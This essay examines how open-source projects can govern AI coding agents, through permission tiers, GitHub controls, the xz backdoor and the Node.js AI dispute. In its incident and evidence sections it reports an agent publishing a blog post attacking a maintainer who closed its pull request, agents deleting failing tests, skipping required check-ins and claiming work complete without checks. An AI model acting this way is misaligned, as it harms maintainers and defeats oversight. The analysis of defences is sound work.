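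Volunteers can still borrow the most useful parts of these standards. They can use a verified library for encryption instead of writing their own, as Firefox does. They can also list a few security requirements, such as "reject a message whose stated length is wrong" or "never write the master password to disk", and link each one to a test. An agent can do much of the drafting.

A maintainer can then check each test by removing the protection it is supposed to cover and running the test again. A test that still passes is worthless. This check would have exposed the temperature test that could never fail, and it takes much less time than reading all the code. The maintainer doesn't need to know who wrote the test.

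A project that can't produce even this much evidence has to rely on what it knows about its contributors. It therefore has a better reason to restrict agents than a well-funded project with strong tests, even if far fewer people use its software. The restriction makes most sense for code without good tests, and the maintainers can relax it as they add tests.

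## Permission by action and by component

Few projects test all their code equally well, so a maintainer may want to restrict agents in one folder but not in another. Permission tiers allow this, unlike a yes-or-no rule for the whole project, because each tier specifies what an agent may do, to which code, and with what human approval.

The risk depends on what the agent does as well as which code it works on. An agent can read code, report a problem, propose a change, merge a change or release a new version. A bad report wastes a maintainer's time, while a bad release can reach every user before anyone notices the mistake. A project can therefore set a separate rule for each action on each part of the program.

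### Proposed scales

Researchers have published several scales of autonomy for agents since mid-2025. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) contain similar scales for programming. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers all kinds of agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) helps companies rate the risk of agents they build. *Soei* (2026), by Khan and K S at Intel, also requires evidence at each level. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) gives each agent a fixed set of tools.

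| Proposal | Levels, from least to most freedom | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer | Framework with worked examples |
| *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* | Six levels, starting with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion | Proposal |
| *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel* | Five levels, from work that people control to work that AI coordinates | Proposal |
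| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | Observe; recommend; act after approval; act alone within limits; delegate to other agents | Proposal |
| *TrustX ARC* | Five levels of autonomy, plus 20 risk factors for coding assistants | Proposal |
| Khan and K S | Five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended | Prototype that records agents' work but blocks nothing |
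| *A Deterministic Control Plane* | Read only; write in listed folders; run Git and deployment tools; write code; coordinate other agents | Design for software that enforces the tiers |

There is little evidence yet on whether tiers reduce harm. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists human control over merging as documented practice, risk-based permissions as "emerging", and automatic merging of low-risk changes as experimental.

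Some of the ideas are still useful. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's independence as a design choice, separate from its ability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step, so a better model doesn't automatically justify a higher tier. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* applies its levels to how people use an agent, not to the product, so the same agent could work freely on a program's help pages and under close supervision on its encryption. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so.

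*A Deterministic Control Plane* comes closest to a rule about particular files. Its second tier, for agents that scan code or write documentation, allows writing only in listed folders. The software works out a file's real location before each write, so an agent with access to "docs" can't reach the encryption code by asking for "docs/../crypto". Agents in this tier also can't use the command line, which would let them change files elsewhere. But the agents a password manager's developers would most want to confine, those that write code, can use the command line and have no folder limit.

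### What GitHub can enforce

A project's main defense against unwanted merges is a protected branch, a version of the code to which GitHub allows changes only if they meet the project's conditions, such as passing tests or being approved. Agents make this protection more important because the permission that lets an agent upload its work to a project also lets it merge that work, unless a rule on the main branch prevents it.

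A project can list code owners, the people responsible for particular files or folders. It can also have GitHub block any merge that changes those files until one of their owners approves. GitHub uses the list in the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't remove an owner and avoid that owner's review in the same pull request. The list itself needs an owner too, or an agent could remove the encryption code's owners in one pull request and change the code in a later one.

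The approval has to come from someone other than the author, which is awkward for a project with one maintainer. If her agent works through her account, GitHub treats her as the author and won't let her approve its changes. A separate account for the agent solves this and gives the project a record of who did what, which Manji's team lacked. Copilot's agent has its own identity, but GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who gave it the task, as Farrag and Saber report in *Where Accountability Lives* (2026). A sole maintainer who requires approvals and uses Copilot therefore needs a second reviewer or an exception to her rule.

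Restricted credentials limit the damage an agent can do. A GitHub access token, which is a password for a program, can cover one project and exclude that project's settings. Such a token would have kept Manji's agents from switching off the approval requirement. A token also needs separate permission to change the files that control GitHub's automatic jobs. But it can't allow changes to the interface folder while forbidding changes to the encryption folder, so a project has to enforce that distinction when someone tries to merge a change.

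Projects can protect releases by requiring a person to complete the final step. In May 2026, the JavaScript package registry npm, which GitHub owns, made this possible for all its packages. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), an automated system can upload a new version to a queue, where it waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. npm calls this "proof-of-presence". GitHub has since added tokens that can only put a version in the queue. For a program that users download directly, a maintainer can similarly control releases by signing each version with a key on a device that agents can't reach.

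GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that someone who stole an npm token that bypassed two-factor authentication could use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer. GitHub now requires two-factor authentication for those actions.

### Limits on who may contribute

In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can change the code. In June, it let projects cap the number of open pull requests from anyone else, and it later extended the collaborators-only option to bug reports. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, an agent's pull requests count toward its user's limit, although drafts don't.

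Maintainers can exempt people they trust from the cap. Since 28 October, they can also have GitHub exempt people automatically once their account reaches a certain age or the project has merged a certain number of their changes, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*.

Vouching systems instead rely on people the project already trusts to recommend newcomers. The project automatically closes pull requests from anyone nobody has vouched for. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, published a tool called Vouch that works this way. IT Brief New Zealand reports that maintainers are turning to "trust systems" in general, but that doesn't show how well these systems work.

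These limits control how much work arrives and from whom, but not how dangerous it is. A cap of two open pull requests applies equally to a translated menu and a new encryption routine, and it doesn't cover maintainers' own agents.

### Exceptions to enforced rules

Farrag and Saber examined the documentation for GitHub's controls and for four coding agents. They classified 18 ways of checking an agent's work, of which 15 hold the work back until the check happens. In 13 of those 15, someone can turn the check off, leave it off or bypass it. They did not study how projects set the controls in practice.

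GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes an exemption that silently skips a project's rules, intended for trusted automation that makes many changes. GitHub's documentation also suggests adding Copilot's agent to a list of exempt accounts if a rule about commit authors blocks it. A maintainer who does this to finish one task may leave the agent exempt from the other rules in the same set. Before relying on a protected branch, a project should check who can change the branch's rules and which accounts are exempt.

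### Instructions that an agent may ignore

Most coding agents read an instruction file before they start work. According to Scientific Python, a guide for developers of scientific software, the common format, AGENTS.md, covers how to run the tests and which traps to avoid. A project can also put prohibitions in it, as borgmatic did. Scientific Python notes that Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md by default, so a project has to link it to a file that Claude Code does read.

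An agent may read an instruction and still not follow it. In a small test for *Hedwig* (2026), Claude Code's instructions required it to check with the developer before four of its changes. It made two of them without asking. In *GitHubのルールセットで「意図しないマージ」を防ぐ*, a Japanese guide to GitHub's rulesets, Tokuda (德田, 2026) warns that agents commonly delete a test because it failed. He recommends preventing unwanted merges through GitHub's settings rather than instructions to the agent.

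The agent's own program can also enforce limits. These limits are stronger than a written request but weaker than GitHub's rules. For example, Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second AI model checks actions before they happen. Farrag and Saber report that by default this mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved and from turning off automated checks. A person can override the block, and the mode is off by default in unattended runs, where the protection would be most useful. A limit that the user only states in conversation can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space.

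### How often setups grant broad rights

Developers can approve whole classes of commands in advance so that an agent doesn't keep stopping to ask. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such approvals in 3,171 public GitHub projects. Of these, 2,660 had a working setup for coding agents, and the other 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular jobs.

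| What the setup contains | Number | Share of 2,660 setups |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that approve a very broad class of commands | 67 | 2.5% |
| A skill that approves a broad set of tools | 101 | 3.8% |
| Either kind of approval | 165 | 6.2% |
| An add-on tool with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% |

The 15.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many setups grant broad rights. More than half of those setups count only because an update could change an add-on tool's code. The share that approve broad classes of commands or tools is 6.2%.

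One such approval lets an agent run any Python program. A Python program can edit files, delete them or send them elsewhere, so this approval could let the agent get around a rule that limits its editing tool to one folder. In Claude Code, approvals granted by a skill last only until the user's next message, but the agent can do damage before then.

The true rate could be higher or lower than 6.2%. Kapner and colleagues found many of the projects through lists and labels that advertise agent tools, so the sample isn't typical of GitHub. They also examined only files in public projects, so they missed approvals that developers keep on their own machines. But a broad approval may have no effect if another setting overrides it, and they didn't observe what any agent did.

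It is also hard to tell what a permission means. The researchers' scanner originally flagged approvals for "find", a program that searches for files but can also run other commands, and their second checking program did the same. Both were wrong, because Claude Code still asks before it uses "find" to run other commands. A project that copies permission rules from one agent to another should test them first.

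### A grid for a password manager

The grid below shows possible permissions for a hypothetical open-source password manager with several maintainers. Key derivation turns the master password into the key that opens the vault, and autofill enters saved logins on websites.

| Action | Key derivation and encryption | Browser autofill | Interface | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes, because the code is public and attackers' agents can read it too | Yes, but only with a dummy vault, because a hostile web page could give the agent instructions | Yes, but only with a dummy vault, because the screen can show real logins | Yes, because the test data contains no real passwords |
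| Report | Yes, in private and without a required test case, because weak keys cause no visible failure | Yes, in private and with a web page that triggers the flaw, so a maintainer can confirm it | Yes, in public unless it exposes secrets, because most faults here don't help attackers | Yes, if the agent shows that the test passes even without the protection it should check |
| Propose | Only a small repair to a confirmed flaw, which a developer has reviewed first, because bad encryption can look and work normally | Yes, if a developer has reviewed it first, because a mistake may appear on only a few websites | Yes, even if nobody has reviewed it, because a maintainer can see many mistakes on the screen | Yes, even if nobody has reviewed it, because a maintainer can break the code and see whether the test fails |
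| Merge | No; two people must approve, including a cryptography expert, because a later fix can't protect stolen copies of a vault | No; the person responsible for autofill must approve, because a mistake could give a login to a fake website | Only simple lists of colors and spacing, because they contain no code; a person merges the rest | No; a person must approve, because a weaker test could hide mistakes in the other three parts |
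| Release | No; a maintainer must approve, because users may encrypt their only copy badly | No; a maintainer must approve, because an update can't take back an exposed password | No; the agent may prepare a release, but a maintainer must approve it because it contains the whole program | Not applicable, because users don't run the tests |

Under these rules, an agent could propose the fix for the cut-off menu without anyone reading it first, but a person would have to merge it. A menu that sets when the vault locks belongs in the first column, whatever folder its file is in. Any file that nobody has classified belongs there too.

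The project can enforce the merge row through GitHub's code owners and required approvals, and the release row with a separate signing key. The other rows depend largely on cooperation. The project can't stop anyone's agent from reading public code, and GitHub's limits on proposals and reports depend on who sends them, not which tool wrote them. The project should therefore choose its merge and release rules on the assumption that some people will ignore the other rules.

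### Getting from a harmless file to critical code

The four parts of the program are less separate than they appear in the grid. In many programs, the interface code runs in the same process as the encryption code and receives the master password when the user types it. A build script could replace an encryption routine without changing the file that contains it. Tests run on a developer's computer or a build server, and either may hold the passwords needed to publish a release.

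A file's column should depend on what the file can affect. The strictest column should include build scripts, the dependency list, the settings for automatic jobs and the screen that accepts the master password. For the same reason, the grid lets agents merge only lists of colors and spacing.

The project should run tests for unreviewed changes on machines that hold no secrets. GitHub now guards against a common mistake in public projects by blocking by default a type of automatic job that can access the project's secrets when an outsider opens a pull request. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) explains that the outsider's code could steal those secrets if the job ran it. Public projects can still allow such jobs, and private projects keep the old default.

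Someone has to keep the list of sensitive files up to date, because a new feature can connect parts that used to be separate. Developers can reduce this work by running the encryption code in its own process, so the rest of the program can't read the key from memory. But the interface would still receive the master password unless they also moved the screen where users enter it.

### When approval becomes routine

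A maintainer who approves agents' changes all day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues identify approvals given without real thought as an open problem for agents that need a user's permission. GitHub records these approvals like any others. Farrag and Saber cite earlier research on the software projects Qt, VTK and ITK, which found more defects after release in parts of the code whose changes received little discussion during review.

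Tiers can help if they leave people with fewer decisions. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a month to review 100 changes, or six minutes for each. If 20 are color changes that can merge without her review, and the project turns away another 40 for breaking its proposal rules, she has 15 minutes for each of the remaining 40. The benefit disappears if she accepts more changes, or if sorting them takes up the time she saved.

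Projects can also require evidence before asking a person to approve a change. In a small sample of 45 coding-agent sessions, Khan and K S estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. Of the 322 tasks that agents marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and that claim. A project can prevent this by requiring tests to pass on the final version. It can also cancel approvals whenever the code changes, so that no approval carries over to lines the reviewer hasn't seen. These rules save reviewers from checking things a computer can check, though they don't make anyone read carefully.

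### Undisclosed agents

The rules for proposals depend on the project knowing when an agent wrote something, but contributors can choose not to disclose it. Claude Code normally adds a credit to its commits, but Farrag and Saber note that users can turn this off. According to Scientific Python, Kubernetes forbids AI credits in commits and asks for disclosure in the pull request's description instead. Without disclosure, reviewers have to guess from the code, and they may wrongly accuse people of using an agent.

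The best reply is to apply the merge and release rules to everyone. If every change to key derivation needs two approvals, including an expert's, the project doesn't have to find out who wrote it. GitHub's pull request limits also avoid the problem, because they count a person's submissions however that person produced them.

This has the drawback of making the rules stricter for people who don't use AI. A volunteer who has written good encryption code for years would need the same approvals as an agent. That seems fair for the most sensitive files, since people acting in good faith can also make serious mistakes, as the Debian maintainer did who made OpenSSL's keys guessable. For the rest of the program, a project may do better to ask contributors to disclose AI use and accept that some won't.

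### The xz backdoor

Identity-based tiers, such as a rule that trusted accounts need less review, have a more serious weakness, which is that an attacker can earn trust. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. By 2023 Jia Tan was a maintainer and publishing releases.

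In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor. The code was hidden in compressed files that looked like test data. A build script in the release download extracted it and added it to the library, but the malicious part of the script wasn't in the project's public code. On some Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loaded the library, so an attacker with the right key could run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, investigated because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He reported the backdoor on 29 March, before it reached most stable versions of Linux.

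A rule for agents would not have applied to Jia Tan, who would have had the most freedom under a tier for trusted people. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* points out that the malicious releases from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, also came from trusted accounts. GitHub's automatic exemptions are based on an account's age and its record of accepted changes, and Jia Tan had both an old account and such a record. Coding agents make that record easier to produce, as Ladybird's developers feared.

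Rules based on actions and components would have done better if they had applied to maintainers. If xz had required a second person to approve binary test files, Jia Tan would have had to explain them. Building the release automatically from the public code would have left out the malicious script, so the hidden code would have stayed inactive. But a more patient attacker could have disguised the script in the public code, or controlled the second reviewer's account as well.

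For npm packages, staged publishing would stop someone who had stolen only an automated system's token, but not a malicious maintainer, who could approve the release. Stopping a malicious maintainer requires a second, independent one. Xz had only one maintainer besides Jia Tan, and he had accepted Jia Tan's help because he couldn't keep up with the work.

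## Who has the authority to decide

In most open-source projects, the maintainers decide what agents may do, because they control what enters the code. Others can overrule or work around them. A foundation can impose a policy on all its projects, GitHub can suspend an account, a Linux distribution can refuse a release, and a government can fine a company that sells the software. Users usually have the least say, even though they may lose the most from a bad decision.

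### What each party can do

Maintainers can refuse any change, block any contributor and stop work whenever they like. They can't stop others from forking the project (copying the code and developing it separately), because open-source licenses allow that. Maintainers know the code best but may know little about who runs it. Rsync's maintainer, for instance, hadn't tested some unusual backup setups that his update broke. Maintainers lose time and reputation when they make a mistake, but seldom money, since their licenses disclaim any warranty.

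Foundations often hold a project's trademarks, money and legal agreements. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js and other JavaScript projects, has a binding *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants*. Anyone who submits code to one of the foundation's projects agrees to remain responsible for it, however much an AI helped. The Academy Software Foundation, which supports open-source software for filmmaking, says contributors must name the AI tool and model they used. The Eclipse Foundation's *AI policy template* permits AI, but it is only a draft recommendation to projects. None of the three bans AI-written code.

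GitHub can suspend an account across its whole site, whereas a project can block it only within that project. GitHub also has the account's email address and a record of its activity elsewhere on the site. But GitHub knows little about what a particular file does, and it sells a coding agent, which gives it a commercial reason to keep welcoming agents. Projects can move to another host, and Yang and colleagues mention that a few have done so in response to AI contributions.

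A Linux distribution chooses which version of a program its users receive. Fedora's packager withdrew the faulty rsync release, and a distribution that distrusted agents could keep an older version. It would then have to adapt every security fix to the old code, and a distribution's own edits can go badly wrong, as Debian's change to OpenSSL did. A company that builds a library into a product faces the same choice, but it may also have the money to hire a reviewer.

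AI developers control how their own agents behave by default, for example whether an agent will merge a change that nobody has read. They know more than anyone about their models' typical mistakes. But they control only their own products, and someone who dislikes the defaults can run a downloadable model instead.

| Party | What it can compel | What it knows | What it pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
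| Maintainers | What enters the project and its releases | The code, but not every use of it | Time and reputation |
| Foundations | Terms for contributing to their projects | Copyright, contracts and funding | Legal costs and sponsors' trust |
| Hosting platforms | Who may have an account, and which controls projects can use | Account details and activity across projects | Customers, if projects leave |
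| Distributors | Which version their users receive by default | How the program fits with the rest of the system | Emergency repairs and users' trust |
| Companies that build on the code | Which version goes into their products, and terms for suppliers they pay | Their own products and customers | Repairs, lawsuits and sometimes fines |
| End users | Nothing, though they can switch, complain or stop donating | Whether the program works for them | Stolen money, exposed secrets or lost files |
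| AI developers | Their own agents' default behavior, and who may use their services | Their models' typical mistakes | Customers and reputation |
| Governments | Companies' legal duties, and conditions for what agencies buy | Reports of attacks, but little about particular code | Public trust and the security of their own systems |

### The Node.js petition

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, mostly on servers. Its Technical Steering Committee settles disputes that the developers can't resolve themselves. Committee member Matteo Collina wrote the change that was in dispute in early 2026.

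Collina had built a virtual file system, which lets a program load files from memory as if they were on a disk, and disclosed that he had used Claude Code. According to heise online's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?*, he focused on the design and on reviewing the code, and left the agent to write the tests, the documentation and many variations of similar functions. Collina writes in his blog, Adventures in Nodeland, that he could not have done it as a holiday side project without AI. The change was 19,000 lines long according to the petition against it, and more than 21,000 according to heise online.

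Fedor Indutny, another Node.js developer, objected on legal grounds. Everyone who contributes to Node.js signs the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. Indutny argued that AI-generated code can't count as open source because it neither credits the people whose work the model learned from nor comes with a license from them.

In his petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, he added that Node.js is critical infrastructure running on millions of servers, and warned that AI-written changes to its core would damage the reputation that careful handwritten work had earned. He asked the committee to vote no on the question "Is AI-assisted development allowed?", and more than 80 developers signed.

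The committee was already working on a policy. On 4 March one of its members, RafaelGSS, proposed guidelines in *doc* (2026) that allowed AI-assisted code, and Indutny formally objected. Collina suggested an official vote and said he would consult the OpenJS Foundation's board. In April the project's developers met in London, where they discussed a legal opinion from the foundation and whether a ban was feasible or desirable. Wu and Cheung's *Trip report* (2026) describes a wide range of opinions. Participants also suggested that anyone planning a large change should first write a short design document and get maintainers to agree to it.

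By 6 May Collina had split off a smaller version of his change. At its meeting that day, the committee planned to hold the smaller version until the AI policy was ready, according to the minutes (Node.js, 2026). On 27 May, according to the next minutes (Node.js, 2026), the committee noted that it had heard nothing for two weeks and could treat the objections to the guidelines as dismissed. RafaelGSS dismissed Indutny's objection two days later.

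The smaller feature came out before the policy after all, on 24 June, according to du Hamel's *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)* (2026). The guidelines were still an open proposal then. They appear in du Hamel's *Node.js 26.8.0 (Current)* (2026), the notes for a release on 26 August. That release also documented a limit on open pull requests and added an instruction file for coding agents.

The petition failed to get a ban. Node.js' draft *AI use policy and guidelines* makes contributors fully responsible for every change. If they haven't personally understood, tested and verified AI-generated code, reviewers will probably close the pull request unread. Neither the discussion of the guidelines nor the minutes of the two May meetings record the vote the petition asked for.

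The committee had a good reason for its two-week rule, since one absent person could otherwise block a volunteer project indefinitely. But the rule ended the objection without settling whether Indutny was right about copyright. Collina also approved the guidelines that allowed his way of working, and he sat on the committee that would have voted on them. The outcome would have been easier to defend if he had stepped aside and the remaining members had voted.

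The petition wasn't representative either. Its signers were developers with strong feelings about the issue, and nobody had chosen them to speak for the people whose data passes through those millions of servers.

### Sanctioning an agent

At Node.js, everyone knew who had submitted the change and could question him about it. Matplotlib's maintainers had no such person to question about crabby-rathbun, an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a platform people use to run their own agents. According to Manita and Amari, maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request on 11 February 2026, two days after it arrived. The agent then attacked him in a blog post. Under Matplotlib's contributor guide, outside AI tools may not open pull requests or post comments by themselves. The project may also ban people for misusing AI or report them to GitHub.

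The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of guarding his territory. It circulated on GitHub.

Matplotlib's rule kept the code out, but a project's contribution policy doesn't apply to someone else's website. Bans also do little to deter agents. A human contributor may have spent years building a reputation under one name and would be embarrassed to lose it, but an agent's account may be a few days old, and its operator can open another. Curl's maintainer had the same trouble with people he banned for sending AI-written reports.

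A sanction therefore has to affect the person who runs the agent. SymPy's policy had no rule for agents acting alone, and Manita proposed adding one the day after the project learned of crabby-rathbun's pull request. The project closed his proposal in March without adopting it, and the underlying issue was still open on 7 May.

Node.js's contributor guide lets moderators act without notice against both an unauthorized automated account and its owner, but they still have to find the owner. GitHub's terms make the person who sets up a machine account responsible for what it does. GitHub has that person's email address, though a throwaway address may not lead to anyone. A court could order GitHub to hand over its records in a defamation case, but few volunteers would want to pay for a lawsuit.

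Manita and Amari suggest that platforms label bot accounts and let people report an "autonomous agent" as a specific kind of abuse. That would help projects recognize agents sooner. A vouching system would protect the code better, because the project wouldn't have to punish an unknown person afterward, but it wouldn't have prevented the blog post.

This one account is weak evidence for a general rule. Manita and Amari acknowledge that nearly all the direct evidence about autonomous contributors in open source comes from it.

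### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell products containing software in the EU. It puts lighter duties on open-source software stewards. A steward is a foundation or other organization that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. The Act doesn't cover people who only contribute code to a free project that someone else is responsible for.

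| Who | Main duties | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Manufacturer | Assess risks, check components, sell nothing with a known exploitable vulnerability, and repair flaws for a support period of normally at least five years | 11 December 2027 | The same |
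| Open-source steward | Write a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop | 11 December 2027 | None |
| Volunteer who publishes free software without commercial activity | None | Not applicable | None |

A product's class under the Act affects how the manufacturer proves that it complies, but no class restricts who may write the code. A company could sell a password manager written entirely by agents if it met the security requirements.

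Suppose the company uses a free encryption library maintained by two volunteers. From December 2027, the company will have to exercise "due diligence" over the library. The Act's introductory text suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates and has any known vulnerabilities. The company could also ask whether the volunteers let agents merge code, but the Act doesn't require it to ask, and the volunteers don't have to answer.

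If the company finds a vulnerability in the library, it must report it to the maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written. The Act doesn't distinguish between fixes by people and fixes by agents, so a company might have to send an agent's patch to a project that bans AI-written code. The project could use the report, reject the patch and write its own, as NLnet Labs' policy allows. A project that refuses even AI-assisted reports, as stb does, would be rejecting information that the law required the company to send.

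A foundation that counts as a steward could put rules for agents in the security policy it is required to have. If it fails to meet its duties, authorities can order it to correct the failure but can't fine it, so the Act gives it only a weak incentive to control what its projects do.

The EU has also updated its law on defective products, which lets people claim compensation without proving negligence. The new version covers software and counts the destruction of personal data as harm. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free software developed outside commercial activity. If a company sells a backup program that includes a volunteer's library, and a defect in the library destroys a customer's photos, the company can be liable but the volunteer is not.

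The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, with the heaviest duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Writing software is not on its list of high-risk uses, and the Act doesn't restrict agent-written code as such.

### Project policies and AI frameworks

Manita and Amari's June 2026 study compares the policies of six open-source organizations with the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and two ISO standards. One ISO standard covers how an organization manages its use of AI, and the other covers how it assesses the risks.

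They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on six subjects. A 0 means the policy doesn't mention the subject. A 5 means it has a mandatory rule that covers autonomous agents, with some way to verify or enforce it.

| Subject | SymPy | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
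| Human oversight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewers' workload | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (out of 30)** | **12** | **20** | **18** | **18** | **10** | **7** |

The individual scores are more useful than the totals. Matplotlib and OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud software, both total 18, but only matplotlib bans autonomous agents. The individual scores also reflect what each organization worries about. Apache and the Linux Foundation, which as foundations face the legal risk, give detailed advice on licensing and none on human oversight. SymPy and matplotlib, whose maintainers have to read the pull requests, give detailed advice on human oversight and little on licensing.

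Manita and Amari conclude that some projects require more than the law does. LLVM's contributors must be able to answer questions about their code without going back to the AI, while the AI Act requires only that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and step in. The comparison is loose, because the Act's oversight provisions don't apply to someone who uses a coding agent to write a patch. But LLVM's rule does show that volunteers can set strict requirements without waiting for a regulator.

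The frameworks include some measures that none of the six policies provide. The ISO standards call for documented roles and for risk assessment at every stage, whereas the policies focus on what a contributor declares when submitting code. NIST's framework calls for a way to contain and undo an AI system's actions, but after the crabby-rathbun incident, maintainers had to clean up by hand in each project.

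Neither the policies nor the frameworks did much to protect reviewers from a flood of submissions. That gap has narrowed since the study's data ends in May, because GitHub now lets projects cap open pull requests and Node.js has documented such a limit. Manita and Amari also found nothing to protect a third party attacked by an agent, as Shambaugh was. They propose extending the AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. That would be a poor fit, because the ban concerns vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and Shambaugh complained about a public attack on his character.

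Manita wrote the amendment that SymPy didn't adopt, so he was judging a dispute he had taken part in, and independent raters still need to check the study's scores. The six subjects also leave out how critical the code is, so a policy could score 30 while treating a change to an encryption routine exactly like a change to a menu. A project that adopted these frameworks would have to document who is responsible for AI-written code, but would get no guidance on which code should be off-limits to agents.

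### Whether users should have a say

Maintainers have a strong case for deciding alone. Many work unpaid and publish their software under a license that lets anyone use, change or fork it, on the condition that nobody holds them liable. Downloading free software doesn't entitle users to direct the maintainers' work, and anyone who dislikes their policy on agents can keep the old version or find another program.

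However, most people affected by a library never chose it. Most of the patients whose data leaked in the hospital break-in that began with Heartbleed had probably never heard of OpenSSL. They couldn't have switched to a different encryption library or maintained a fork. They hadn't accepted OpenSSL's license either, so it is hard to argue that its disclaimer settles what anyone owes them.

That argument shows that somebody owes those patients protection, but the hospital company is the obvious candidate. It chose the software, took the patients' money and could have paid someone to check what it was running. EU law now divides responsibility in much the same way, putting duties on companies that sell software and exempting unpaid volunteers.

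Users and governments also face a practical limit on what they could command. If a government prohibited volunteer maintainers from using agents, the maintainers would have to do more work by hand for the same pay, often none, and some would quit. An encryption library with no maintainer is probably more dangerous than one whose maintainer carefully reviews an agent's patches.

Maintainers' authority is easier to defend when they refuse code than when they accept it. Nobody is entitled to have a change merged, so a project that bans agents wrongs no contributor, although it may hurt users if it also ignores vulnerabilities found by AI. A project that lets agents merge unread code puts users' passwords and files at risk without their seeing it. Those users have a good claim to be told honestly how the project works, in time to stop using the software if they want to. The dispute over rsync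 might have been calmer if users had known about the new way of working before they found Claude's name in the commits.

### Disclosure, funding and purchasing

Disclosure takes little effort and leaves the maintainers in charge. In 2023 Apache suggested that contributors label AI-generated changes, and OpenInfra later made labels mandatory, with separate ones for AI-generated and AI-assisted code. But contributors may hide their use of AI if a label brings suspicion or a slower review. At the London meeting, Node.js developers also worried that disclosure might raise new legal and ethical objections.

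Labels that only record whether AI was involved will become less informative as agents draft a larger share of code. Users of a password manager would learn more from a statement that two people read every change to the encryption code. Node.js's draft guidelines recommend keeping AI brand names out of commit messages so that companies can't use the project's history for marketing. However, this would make it harder to compare defects in code written by different companies' models.

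**Funding with conditions** respects maintainers' freedom, because they can turn the money down. A group of companies might pay for a second reviewer if a project agreed to require two human approvals before merging any agent's change to its encryption code. Sharing the cost makes sense because it avoids duplicate reviews. Suppose 500 companies use a library, and reviewing a year's changes properly takes 400 hours. Separate reviews would take 200,000 hours in total, whereas each company would pay for only 48 minutes of a shared one.

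The money available now is often small. In May, Node.js's steering committee was discussing how to spend about $50,000, possibly on someone to make the project's tests more reliable. At $100 an hour, that would pay one person to work about quarter-time for a year. One member objected that the problem would come back afterward, and Collina replied that the money would at least ease it now. A condition that requires permanent extra review needs permanent funding, or volunteers will have to do the work when the grant runs out.

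The funder's interests matter too. An AI company might prefer projects that welcome agents, while some of Servo's supporters threatened to stop donating if it relaxed its ban. A project that depends on one large donor may be unable to refuse in practice, even if it has the formal right to.

**Buyers' requirements** have more force, because a company that wants the contract has to comply. A government agency could require any supplier of a password manager to have people review all changes to key derivation, whoever wrote them, and to keep records that distinguish an agent's approvals from a person's. The supplier would have to do the same for the free libraries it uses, perhaps by reviewing each new version before including it.

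Such requirements can be short-lived. The US government used to make software suppliers attest that they followed NIST's secure development practices, but in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that rule and let each agency decide whether to require attestation.

Companies may also ask unpaid volunteers to do the paperwork. In 2022 a large company sent curl's Daniel Stenberg a list of security questions and demanded answers within 24 hours. He offered to answer once the company signed a support contract. A buyer can avoid this by stating that the supplier is responsible for the checks even if a volunteer doesn't fill in a form.
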